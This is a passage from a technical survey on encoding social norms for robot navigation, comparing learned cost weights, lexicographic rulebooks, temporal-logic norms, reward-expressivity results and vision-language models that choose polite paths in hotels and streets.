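Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design treats a written cost function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and needs neither demonstrations nor choices. The method assumes that the designer tested her function in certain situations and was probably satisfied with the robot's behaviour there. The robot evaluates that behaviour under each possible true cost function, and assigns more probability to the functions under which it does well.

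Suppose the designer tested the robot in a room where, before any penalty for crossing a conversation, driving around two talkers cost only 2 more than driving between them. She set the weight on crossed conversations to 5 and was satisfied when the robot took the detour. It would have taken the same path with a weight of 10 or 50, so the test gives no reason to prefer 5. In the lobby, the detour costs 7 more, so a robot that treats 5 as the true weight drives between the guests. A cautious robot compares the worst cases instead. If the true weight is 50, the path between the guests costs 64, while the path around them costs 21 whatever the weight, so the robot goes around.

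This method would have prevented her original mistake in the lobby without requiring her to collect any data. But the robot needs information about which situations she had in mind, and she has to decide which weights are possible. If she allows values up to 50, a robot that always plans for the worst case will travel almost 50 extra metres if necessary to avoid interrupting one conversation.

### What the demonstrations leave open

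Replacing the designer's guesses with weights learned from people's behaviour only partly removes the ambiguity Okal and Arras described. The ten porters' drives fit the weights 0.30, 0.72 and 5.14, but they fit 1, 1 and 9.2 equally well. With either set, the detour's cost is 2.2 lower than that of the path between the talkers, and the model predicts that nine drivers out of ten will take the detour. Infinitely many other sets of weights give the same result.

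The two sets of weights lead to different behaviour in another building. Suppose driving round a conversation there adds 12 metres and brings the robot no closer to anyone. With the learned weights, the detour costs 3.6 and interrupting the conversation costs 5.14, so the robot goes round. With the other set, the detour costs 12 and the interruption 9.2, so it drives through. We can't tell from the porters' behaviour in the lobby which set is right, because they may have taken the detour out of respect for the conversation or because they hardly cared about a few extra metres.

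Well-chosen questions and drives in more varied places reduce this kind of ambiguity, but disagreement between people is harder to deal with. If five porters drive between two guests with phones and five go round them, the best fit gives both paths the same cost, as if the porters were indifferent, though all of them may have had firm opinions. The designer gets an exact number that doesn't show that half the staff would object to whatever the robot does.

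A program also can't learn a weight for a feature that the designer left out. For example, porters might keep 1.6 metres away from guests with suitcases and 0.8 metres from everyone else. If the robot's features don't distinguish the two kinds of guest, and half the guests have suitcases, the program will probably settle on about 1.2 metres for everyone. The robot then comes too close to guests with suitcases and makes unnecessary detours around the others. More demonstrations only reduce the uncertainty in the 1.2-metre estimate. A neural network can discover features by itself, but only from information in its input.

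Demonstrations also record habits that have little to do with the norm. Marpally and colleagues found this when operators in the ACME project could make their robots say phrases such as "Excuse me". Operators who drove a robot by remote control in Singapore and Spain used speech much more often than those in Japan who walked along with a suitcase robot and spoke for themselves, although the two groups recorded similar amounts of driving. Marpally and colleagues suggest that the remote operators had less control, and that pedestrians near the suitcase robots reacted mainly to the person holding the handle. A program that learned from all these recordings without knowing how people had operated the robots could easily mistake the difference for a cultural one. (Whether a robot should copy people's habits at all is a separate, ethical question.)

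Learned behaviour can also fit less well in new places. Marpally and colleagues tested ViNT and NoMaD, two neural networks that navigate from camera images and were trained partly on the SCAND recordings. On average, ViNT's predicted end points were 0.46 metres from the human driver's on SCAND and 0.85 metres on ACME. NoMaD's errors were 0.79 and 1.44 metres. Programs that predict where pedestrians will walk showed a similar drop in accuracy. The best of them, trained on older datasets, predicted people's positions 4.8 seconds ahead with an error of 0.41 metres on those datasets and 1.06 metres for moving pedestrians in ACME. The datasets differed in crowds, cameras and robots as well as customs, so culture explains at most part of these errors.

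### One cost function for keep-left and keep-right

A program can find exactly the right average for its data and still be wrong everywhere. Suppose a hotel chain collects demonstrations from two buildings. In one, 90% of people pass each other on the right, and in the other, 90% pass on the left. The designer includes a feature that is 1 if the robot passes someone on the left and 0 if it passes on the right. If nothing else differs between the two options, the maximum-entropy model predicts that people pass on the left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(w)), where w is the weight. The program chooses the w that matches the data:

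| Training data | Share passing on the left | Learned weight on passing left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-right building only | 10% | +2.2 |
| Keep-left building only | 90% | −2.2 |
| Equal amounts from both | 50% | 0 |
| Three-quarters from the keep-left building | 70% | −0.85 |

With equal amounts of data from each building, the learned side preference disappears, although almost everyone in both buildings has one. The robot then passes on whichever side is shorter, which will often be the wrong side in each building. With unequal amounts, the robot learns a weakened version of the custom in the building with more data and applies it in both. This happens even when the program works correctly, because a single weight can't represent two opposite customs.

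This problem could arise with ACME. About 15.4 hours of its robot recordings come from Singapore and Japan, where people tend to keep left, and 13.9 hours from the United States, Germany and Spain, where they tend to keep right. If a single weight for keeping to one side were learned from all of them, it could end up close to zero, depending on how often the robots passed people and how consistently the operators kept to the local side. Marpally and colleagues don't recommend pooling the recordings this way, and plan to train robots that take culture and the type of robot into account.

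A better model of the paths solves only part of the problem. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues) treats going left or right as a discrete decision, separate from the natural variation within each option. The separation matters because the average of a path on the left and a path on the right leads straight at the oncoming person. A robot using this kind of model would choose a side and stick to it, but if the pooled data were evenly split between left and right, it would have no reason to choose the side that people in the building expect.

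The most direct solution is to give the program the location as an input. In the simplest version, the designer adds a second feature that counts left-hand passes only in the keep-left building. The program can then learn +2.2 for the first building and a correction of −4.4 for the second, while both share the same weights for length and crossed conversations. This works well if she already knows that the passing side varies, but then she could also look up the local custom and write it down. A location label can also hide differences other than culture. *Bi3* (2026) presents a dataset from two culturally distinct places, but it used a different robot at each site and warns that this limits how well the observed differences can be attributed to culture or to the robot.

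Schaible and colleagues also make the passing side an input, but the user sets it directly. Each example in their training data varies only one of the four settings, so the network can learn what each setting does and later combine their effects. Their examples come from a hand-written cost, but the method would also work with human demonstrations if someone labelled them the same way. In the hotel chain, the labels would keep the two customs separate during training, and each building's manager would choose the passing side.

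A robot can also learn separate weights at each site. In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, Johnson and Kuipers describe a robot wheelchair that observes pedestrians, interprets biases in their behaviour as social norms and uses those norms to plan its motion. To keep the number of observations practical, it uses a topological map, which represents a building as connected places instead of exact coordinates. What the wheelchair learns in one corridor can then help it in another.

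How much data this takes depends on how strong the custom is. If 90% of people keep right, the chance that at least five of ten independent passers-by keep left is 0.2%. If 60% keep right, as might happen in a crowded corridor, the chance is 37%. In a crowd, people also follow one another, so ten passers-by may provide little more information than one. A bias also isn't always a norm. People may keep left in a corridor because the lifts are on the left, which gives a robot heading for the stairs no reason to do the same. Cai and colleagues add that pedestrians may negotiate with a robot or deliberately block it in ways that curated datasets don't contain, so even good local data about people can be a poor guide to how they will treat the robot.

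Asking questions reduces the amount of local data the robot needs. The chain's robot could arrive at a third hotel knowing that people keep left in some buildings and right in others, and either ask the manager which custom applies or work it out by watching. If both customs are equally likely at first, one person passing on the right raises the probability of a keep-right building to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. The recordings that cancelled each other out in a single weight are now useful, because the robot can learn from them which customs to expect. But the designer has to know where customs might differ. If staff may slip through a queue in one hotel but not in the other, and she gave both buildings the same weight for queues, the program will average the two customs without warning.

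## Ranking norms instead of adding them up

A robot that learns its weights from people still adds all its costs together. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because saving enough time can then outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm. They propose ranking the norms by importance, setting limits that no saving can outweigh, or writing the norms in a formal logic.

### Everything has a price

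In the lobby, a weight of 10 on crossed conversations sent the robot around the two talkers, because the detour added only 7 to the rest of the cost. If a cleaner ropes off part of the floor and the detour then adds 11, the robot drives between the talkers again. With a weight of 100, it still drives between them if the detour adds more than 100. The compensation argument against weighted sums is that, as long as the weights are fixed, a large enough saving in length outweighs any violation.

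If no detour in the designer's lobby adds more than 60, a weight of 100 works like a ban, but it also determines how the robot trades this norm off against the others. At 100, the robot will take any detour in the building to go around one conversation, even if it has to squeeze past every guest in the queue.

A lexicographic order ranks norms without setting exchange rates between them. A norm counts only when options tie on every higher norm. If conversations rank first, closeness second and length third, the robot goes around the talkers because that path crosses no conversation, and length doesn't affect the choice. If closeness ranks first, the robot drives between them, because that path has 2 metres close to people and the path around them has 4.

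A* can search with a ranking almost as easily as with a sum. The planner keeps a list of totals for each partial path, one per norm, and compares two lists the way a dictionary orders two words, moving to the next entry only after a tie. If all the norms rank above length and at least one path violates none of them, the robot takes such a path, which a weighted sum does not guarantee.

The drawback of this guarantee is that no saving, however large, can justify violating a higher norm. If avoiding interruptions ranked highest, the robot would leave the building and come back through the garden rather than interrupt two people talking. Kirby described social conventions as tendencies. A hotel manager who would accept one interruption to save five minutes treats them that way, so a sum describes his preferences better than a ranking does. The compensation argument is strong for norms that nobody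 would trade away, such as not hitting people, but weaker for much ordinary politeness.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a group of guests fills most of a corridor. The robot can wait until they leave, pass slowly along the wall, or drive straight through:

| Path | Intrusion | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Pass along the wall | 6 | 6 |
| Drive through | 10 | 0 |

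Many people would choose the middle path, but no weighted sum ranks it first. With a weight v on intrusion and w on delay, the three costs are 10w, 6v + 6w and 10v. If the weights are non-negative and not both zero, the average of the first and last costs, 5v + 5w, is less than the cost of the middle path. At least one of the two extreme paths has a cost no higher than this average, so it beats the middle path. If both weights are zero, all three paths tie.

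Learning the weights doesn't help. If all ten porters take the path along the wall, a maximum-entropy program limited to non-negative weights fits their choices best by setting both weights to zero. It then gives each of the three paths a probability of one third.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) list this among the known weaknesses of weighted sums in planning for self-driving cars in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. In their terms, a sum can't capture the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of options that can improve on one measure only by getting worse on another. They add that the right weights depend heavily on the situation and that designers easily misread them.

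A strict ranking also misses the middle path. If intrusion ranks first, the robot waits, and if delay ranks first, it drives through. The robot does pass along the wall if the designer sets a threshold that forbids any intrusion above 6 and then minimises delay. A non-linear cost also works. Squaring both numbers before adding them gives 100, 72 and 100, and taking the larger of the two gives 10, 6 and 10. The example therefore counts against linear trade-offs but doesn't support strict rankings.

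Non-linear costs have their own problem. When totals are squared, the cost of a route is no longer the sum of the costs of its steps. Suppose two routes lead to the same door, one with an intrusion of 6 and no delay, the other with no intrusion and a delay of 7. Their squared costs are 36 and 49, so a standard planner keeps the first and discards the second. If the rest of the way adds another 6 of intrusion, the first route ends at 12² = 144, while the second would have ended at 6² + 7² = 85. The designer could instead square the intrusion in each cell, so that the costs still add up, but this expresses a different norm, which penalises a short, close approach more than a long, mild one.

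### What a single reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies more generally which behaviour a single reward function can describe. A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy gives an action for every state the agent can be in. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more total reward than every unacceptable policy. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

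They prove that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is fine. A hotel could have a similar norm for a robot that drives through two corridors in a row. The robot may keep left or right, but it should stay on the same side in both. Each corridor has one cost for left and one for right. Left-left and right-right together include the same four costs as left-right and right-left, so the two pairs have the same total. The two consistent routes therefore can't both have lower costs than the two inconsistent ones.

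The proof depends on what counts as a state. If the robot's state includes the side it used in the first corridor, the designer can solve the problem by putting a cost on switching. Abel and colleagues also assume a finite environment and policies without randomness, and they ignore how a reward affects learning. In one of their counterexamples, the good policy and a bad one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that its framework would treat such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes.

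To test how often rewards fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

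They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This theorem matters more for a hotel chain, because a designer may find good costs for the lobby and good costs for the corridor, but no costs that are good for both.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can replace several separate rewards, such as one for politeness and one for speed, only if the rule for combining them is a weighted sum. It therefore can't replace a ranking of the rewards, a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets, or a rule that maximises speed once politeness has reached a set level. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when only one of the rewards makes any difference.

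This result applies when a single reward must rank all policies correctly, from best to worst. If the reward only has to rank the best policy first, a suitable Markov reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because a learning robot rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. A* does find the lowest-cost path on a costmap, so the theorem is less of a problem for a designer who works on one known map. It is a bigger problem for methods that learn from preferences, since most of them fit a single reward to people's judgements, and those judgements may follow a ranking or a threshold.

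Keeping the rewards separate avoids the limit. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that a reward made of several numbers can characterise any non-degenerate set of acceptable deterministic policies. Skalse and Abate also note that learning algorithms for rankings and thresholds already exist.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit. They advise against a yes-or-no score, like the one Okal and Arras use in their norm tests, because a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as possible.

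A rulebook ranks rules by priority but can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. If neither outcome meets this condition, the planner may choose either. If the designer ranks every pair of rules, outcomes are ordered lexicographically.

In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks part of the car's lane:

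| Path | Stuck | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 | short |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 | 0 | long |
| Swerve widely | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and the one on length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance unranked between them. This order makes stopping the worst choice and the narrow swerve better than the wide one, but it doesn't settle whether to squeeze past or swerve. Two regions can share this rulebook and each decide how to rank lane keeping against clearance. Cars will squeeze past in a region that puts lane keeping first and swerve in one that puts clearance first. Censi and colleagues planned paths for a research car passing a stationary vehicle, and the car stayed in its lane with one order and crossed the line with the other.

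They prove that such additions never overturn a preference already in the shared rulebook. To keep this guarantee, a region may add new rules only at the bottom of the ranking, which is awkward for norms about which side to pass on. A local keep-left rule would rank below path length, so it would matter only when paths are equally long. The shared rulebook therefore needs its own rule about keeping to the local side, with each region specifying left or right.

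More recent work extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes and changing situations. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives property safety and animal safety as a pair that a designer might leave unranked. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, sorts rules into groups and reorders them to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road. One group, "social interpretability", contains rules that make the car more predictable to others, which is close to what people want from a robot in a corridor.

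### Norms in temporal logic

Some norms are about the order of events, which a costmap can't represent. For instance, a robot should wait until the person ahead has finished at the desk. Linear temporal logic can express this with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, used it to write four norms for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Software turns each formula into a small automaton that tracks how far the norm has progressed. Adding such memory to the robot's state also solved the two-corridor problem.

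When the robot can't follow every norm, it may suspend one for a time step, which adds that norm's weight to the total cost. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injuries. The robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total cost, counting each time step 1% less than the one before.

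In two of the scenarios, there was broken glass on the floor. If the robot vacuumed it up, it would damage itself, and if it left the glass there, it could injure a person who might walk in. In the second scenario it could also warn this person, who was probably on the phone:

| Response | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore the glass for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Warn the person and leave the glass | about 104 |

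The robot vacuumed up the glass when it had no option to give a warning. When it had that option, it was ready to interrupt the phone call and then left the glass on the floor for good. Both choices are sensible, and because the norms are explicit, the designer can see which ones the robot suspended. But about 100 of the 104 comes from never cleaning the room again, and that figure depends on the discount. If each step counted only 0.5% less than the one before, the figure would double to 200 and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead.

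Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore still use a weighted sum, with norm violations as the features, and the compensation argument applies to it. The weights make damage to the robot as bad as a 0.5% chance of injuring someone. The designer must also supply every formula and weight, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Scheutz later wrote that these methods were feasible only in small domains.

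### Obligations and permissions

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, don't assign weights to norms. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, and their program learns both by watching agents that follow the norms. If every agent takes the same action in a given state, that action is obligatory. If they take different actions, all of those actions are permitted. Any action the program hasn't observed is forbidden.

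They tested this in a simulated supermarket. For the task of fetching a basket, the program learned an obligation for 278 of 349 positions, leaving the robot a choice in only the remaining fifth. The robot completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. By comparing two complete shopping trips, the program also inferred that a shopper has to get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave, although nobody had written these steps down.

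Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best way to get somewhere. A single lapse can also mislead the method. Because one of the ten porters drove between the two talkers, the program would classify doing so as permitted. A weighted sum would at least have reflected that the other nine avoided the conversation.

The demonstrations in the basket task came from another program, which had learned from a reward of −1 per step, +1,000 for reaching the basket and −50 per norm violation. The good examples therefore depended on hand-set weights. The simulation was also fully predictable, while a robot in a real lobby would constantly face situations that no demonstration covered.

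### Trivial gains and tolerance bands

Under a strict ranking, a difference too small to matter can decide which path the robot takes. Halder and colleagues compare two paths with the costs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number ranks higher. The robot takes the first path because 3.005 is lower than 3.006. If the numbers stand for intrusion and seconds of delay, the robot is delayed 98 seconds longer to reduce its intrusion by 0.001. Measured quantities almost never tie exactly, so the highest-ranked norm decides nearly every choice.

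A ranking can also ignore serious differences. In another test by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed. They present this as a useful feature, though passengers might disagree.

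Treating small differences as ties is an obvious remedy, but it can leave no best path. Suppose differences in intrusion of up to 0.5 count as ties, and three paths have an intrusion and delay of (0, 3), (0.4, 2) and (0.8, 1). The second path beats the first because they tie on intrusion and the second is faster. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because its intrusion is lower by more than 0.5, so every path loses to another.

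Halder and colleagues avoid such circles by dividing each scale into fixed bands and ranking the band numbers. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collisions have bands 0 and 1, lack of progress has bands 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has bands 0 to 3:

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
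| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The total cost is a weighted sum with weights of 32, 4 and 1, and it always gives the same order as the ranking. The worst possible scores for progress and lane keeping add up to 6 · 4 + 3 = 27, so they can never outweigh a collision, which has a weight of 32. Adding can therefore reproduce a ranking, and compensation is a problem only when the lower features can grow without limit.

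This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose result concerns rewards that add up step by step, because the bands here apply to the whole path. That also means a planner can't build the path cell by cell, so Halder and colleagues use one that samples many complete paths and gradually concentrates on the better ones. With a limited number of samples, it may miss the best path.

They tested the bands on 10,000 small random problems, each with eight requirements. With more bands, the results came closer to those of a strict ranking. This shows the conversion works, but closeness to a strict ranking is an odd goal for a method meant to fix the oversensitivity of strict rankings. The method is also still oversensitive at the edges of the bands. If one band ends at 7, costs of 6.99 and 7.01 fall into different bands, and the lower-ranked norms no longer matter.

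### Weights inside the ranking

Someone still has to write the order and the thresholds. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They propose sorting these into about a dozen groups, so that people only have to agree on the order of the groups. They also suggest learning some numbers from local data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. The safety rules would still rank highest, so misleading data couldn't make the car trade safety for local custom.

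A ranking of a dozen groups of norms is easier to discuss than a dozen weights, but the formulas behind the ranking may still be hard to discuss. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that question whether people can interpret norms written in temporal logic.

Designers may also still need weights within a rank. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge two rules of equal rank by adding them with positive weights. When they did this in a test with a lane change near a junction, the planned path depended on the weight they chose. Halder and colleagues need a weight to decide whether a brief, large violation is worse than a long, small one. A bad weight does less damage here than in an ordinary sum, because it can't affect any higher rule. But if politeness norms all share one rank below safety, the designer of the lobby robot has to set the same weights as before.

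She would also need more than one order. In dense crowds, the operators of the suitcase robots in Japan gave conversations less priority. A rulebook can handle this by reordering its groups, as *ScenicRules* does for ambulances, but someone then has to specify how crowded a lobby must be before the robot may interrupt a conversation.

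## Letting a language or vision model supply the norms

Hotel staff can judge without a numerical threshold when a lobby is crowded enough to excuse an interruption. Designers struggle to write down this kind of knowledge, but large neural networks may already contain much of it because they are trained on huge collections of human text and images, including many scenes of people queuing, chatting and making room for one another. *VLM-Social-Nav*, an early system built on this idea, uses the common-sense knowledge in an existing model and needs no large dataset of its own.

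A vision-language model can also use information that most costmaps leave out. Eirale and colleagues' network receives only people's positions, while a camera image at least includes the guests' phones.

Researchers have used language or vision models to choose among paths that a planner proposes, to give advice that becomes a cost term, and to write or supplement the rewards that train a robot.

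### Choosing among candidate paths

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose paths for Spot, a four-legged robot. A detector finds the people in the camera image, and a laser scanner measures their distances. A neural network then predicts where each person will walk over the next 2.4 seconds. The software adds these predictions to a costmap of obstacles, giving less weight to later predictions.

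An A* planner searches this costmap. By itself, it would return only the shortest path, so the software also has it plan paths through various intermediate points, groups similar results and keeps three to six paths. The software draws these paths, numbered, on the camera image. The vision-language model describes each path in a sentence, picks one and gives a reason. The robot has moved by the time the answer arrives, so the software finds the current candidate closest to the chosen path. A local controller steers the robot along this candidate and sets its velocity to avoid pedestrians.

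GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, chose paths well but was too slow. Fang and colleagues therefore used it to pick paths in 4,851 images from the SCAND recordings, then trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5, to imitate its choices. GPT-4o's output determined which path counted as polite, while the human drivers in SCAND supplied the images and a rough goal direction.

The researchers staged four scenes and ran their system and five others three times in each. In one scene, a person on a ladder wiped a glass wall. In the others, two people talked while walking near a third, someone photographed a friend while a bystander used a phone, and several people queued at a vending machine. Each scene had a social zone that the robot should stay out of. Around the ladder, it was a square with sides of 1.8 metres, and elsewhere it was the area between the people involved. The table gives average times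 in seconds for the first two scenes:

| System | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: time in zone | Walking pair: time to goal | Walking pair: time in zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| GSON (a vision-language model identifies groups) | 30.4 | 8.3 | 38.3 | 1.4 |
| VLM-Social-Nav | 32.2 | 0.7 | not reached in 90 | 0 |
| AttnGraph-RL (reinforcement learning) | 29.1 | 5.7 | not reached in 90 | 0 |
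| ViNT (trained on recorded drives) | 46.2 | 12.3 | 47.1 | 1.4 |
| G-MPC (predicts the movement of groups) | 54.6 | 8.4 | 68.1 | 2.6 |

Fang and colleagues' robot stayed out of the zone in all four scenes. The scene with a man on a ladder is the best argument for using such a model. GSON drove into the area where he might fall because it detects groups, and one person is not a group. A designer who writes costs for queues and conversations will probably overlook ladders too.

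There were only three trials per scene, though, and the researchers chose both the scenes and the zones. The costmap also accounts for much of the politeness. In a separate test on ten scenes, 39% of the planner's paths crossed a group when the costmap contained no predictions of people's movement, but only 9% did when it contained predictions for 2.4 seconds. With those predictions, the model chooses from paths that already mostly avoid crossing groups.

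Its advantage over VLM-Social-Nav also seems to come from comparing whole paths rather than from better judgments about social norms. When Fang and colleagues showed their model only the first 1.2 metres of each path, it picked the same direction as VLM-Social-Nav in 33 of 37 cases.

The model's choice replaces the social cost term and its weight, so the robot could in principle take the compromise along the corridor wall that no weighted sum ranks first. The costmap, the selection of candidates and the local controller still use hand-written numbers. Those numbers are hard to do without, because when the researchers asked a model to draw a path itself, it often drew a straight line to the goal and ignored obstacles.

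Before building the system, Fang and colleagues asked 54 people to choose among three or four paths drawn on images from SCAND, and gave the model each image 12 times. In most images, the model's two most frequent choices matched the paths people favoured. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one in half to two-thirds of the images.

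### Advice that becomes a cost

In *VLM-Social-Nav* the model never sees a path. A fast detector watches the camera image for people, gestures and doors. When it finds one, the software sends the image to GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, with the robot's current heading and speed. The model must answer with a direction (left, straight or right) and a change of speed. The software converts this into a recommended speed v* and turning rate r*, and gives every possible motion a social cost:

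social cost = w₁ · |v − v*| + w₂ · |r − r*|

Here v and r are the speed and turning rate of the motion. The planner adds this cost to its goal and obstacle terms.

Suppose the model recommends turning right at 0.5 radians per second without changing speed. If every weight is 1, driving straight on has a social cost of 0.5, so the robot does not follow the recommendation whenever turning right would add more than 0.5 to the other two terms. The designer no longer has to write the norm as a formula but still has to set five weights, and a large enough reduction in the other terms can still outweigh any norm.

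The system ran on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in four indoor encounters. Its average success rate was at least 27% higher, and its average collision rate at least 19% lower, than those of the same planner without the social cost and of a network trained to copy the SCAND drivers.

However, the prompt contained some of the norms, telling the model to move to the right when passing a person and not to obstruct others. The model could work without these guidelines but did better with them. For a country where people walk on the left, the paper suggests rewording the sentence. This is much easier than replacing a cost term, and anyone at the hotel could do it, but the norm then comes from the designer, not the model.

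In Cai and colleagues' general form of the planning problem, a model's output can also change the weights while the robot is driving. The model could lower the weight on conversations when it detects a dense crowd, as the operators of the suitcase robots in Japan did by instinct. The planner would still minimise a weighted sum, but nobody would have seen the weights in advance.

### Norms in the training reward

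Designers can also use a model before the robot meets anyone, for example to write and revise the reward code, as a language model did in the 2023 system Eureka. This approach has the weaknesses described earlier.

*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single system trained to go from images to movement. A vision-language model with three billion parameters receives the current camera image, the previous five, the robot's positions and the goal. A second network turns the model's internal features into the next five points of the path, and the robot's walking software moves the legs.

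The system learned from seven million examples. About four million were paths from internet videos, simulations and real robots. Another 1.2 million were images in which people had outlined the areas where pedestrians may walk. A larger model wrote 825,000 explanations of navigation decisions, and the remaining million were general questions about images.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning in a simulated city rewarded the robot for good paths. The total reward is a weighted sum of four terms, for social compliance, similarity to an expert path, smoothness and progress. The social term is:

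social reward = 2 / (1 + exp(−(d − d*) / 0.5))

Here d is the path's average distance in metres from ground where pedestrians may not walk, and d* is the same average for the expert path. A path with the same average distance as the expert's scores 1, and the maximum score is 2.

This formula is hand-written, and it rewards something narrower than its name suggests. Its map comes from labels of the ground, so the term doesn't account for personal space, queues or conversations. It can also work against a norm such as keeping right. On a walkway three metres wide, a robot that keeps right, 0.75 metres from the edge, earns only 0.36, compared with 1 at the centre. The term for similarity to the expert also falls, because the expert paths follow the centre line of each walkway.

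Guo and colleagues tested the system on 180 tasks in nine simulated copies of real places, against several earlier networks. CityWalker, which learned from videos of people walking in cities, was the best of these. The researchers measured the share of each route that lay on permitted ground and counted failed runs as zero. Dividing this figure by the success rate gives the share in successful runs alone:

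| System | Runs that succeeded | On permitted ground, failures as zero | On permitted ground, successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CityWalker | 47.8% | 36.1% | 76% |
| SocialNav, trained on paths only | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| With the outlines, explanations and questions added | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |
| The same, without the social reward | 84.7% | 61.4% | 72% |

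Much of the lead over CityWalker in the middle column therefore comes from failing less often. The last two rows show how much the system depends on the hand-written reward. Without it, reinforcement learning taught the robot to take shortcuts over forbidden ground.

In tests on a real four-legged robot at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, SocialNav reached its destination in 51 of 60 attempts and CityWalker in 37, but these figures do not measure whether the robot followed social norms on the way.

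The people who outlined the images were instructed to exclude lawns, flower beds and bicycle lanes outdoors, but to count everything indoors that was not an obstacle as permitted. In a hotel, this rule would permit a robot to drive between two guests in conversation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their reward relies on hand-crafted rules, and suggest that a vision-language model could supply a richer one.

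### Tests of what the models know

The politeness of these systems is limited by how accurate their models are about social norms. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this accuracy with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In many of the questions, norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The model has to choose the best of five actions and the best justification for it.

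Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models tested, got both right on 53.7% of the questions. People got both right on 92.4%, and always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. The researchers examined the answers to 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The models did relatively well on safety but poorly on making their intentions clear to others, which matters for a robot that meets people in corridors.

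Rezaei and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer without the video, so the test contains mostly hard cases, and the score doesn't mean that a robot would be rude half the time. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do considerably better, since models with stronger general reasoning tended to score higher on this test too. When the researchers gave a model similar examples from the collection, its score rose by 10% on new questions and nearly doubled on videos of robots.

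Knowing a general norm, such as helping a friend out of the mud, is different from knowing the etiquette of a particular country, such as Singapore. *NormAd* (2024) tested language models on local etiquette with 2,600 descriptions of social situations from 75 countries. The models had to judge whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, given more or less specific information about the culture. They struggled at every level of detail, but particularly when given only the country or a general value.

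Adding "you are in Singapore" to a robot's prompt may not be enough to adapt its behaviour, because the model may recognise the country and still not apply its customs. A designer who knows the custom should state it, as VLM-Social-Nav proposes for walking on the left. If she doesn't know it, the model may not know it either. However, the test covers etiquette described in text and gives little evidence about how much distance to keep or which side to pass on.

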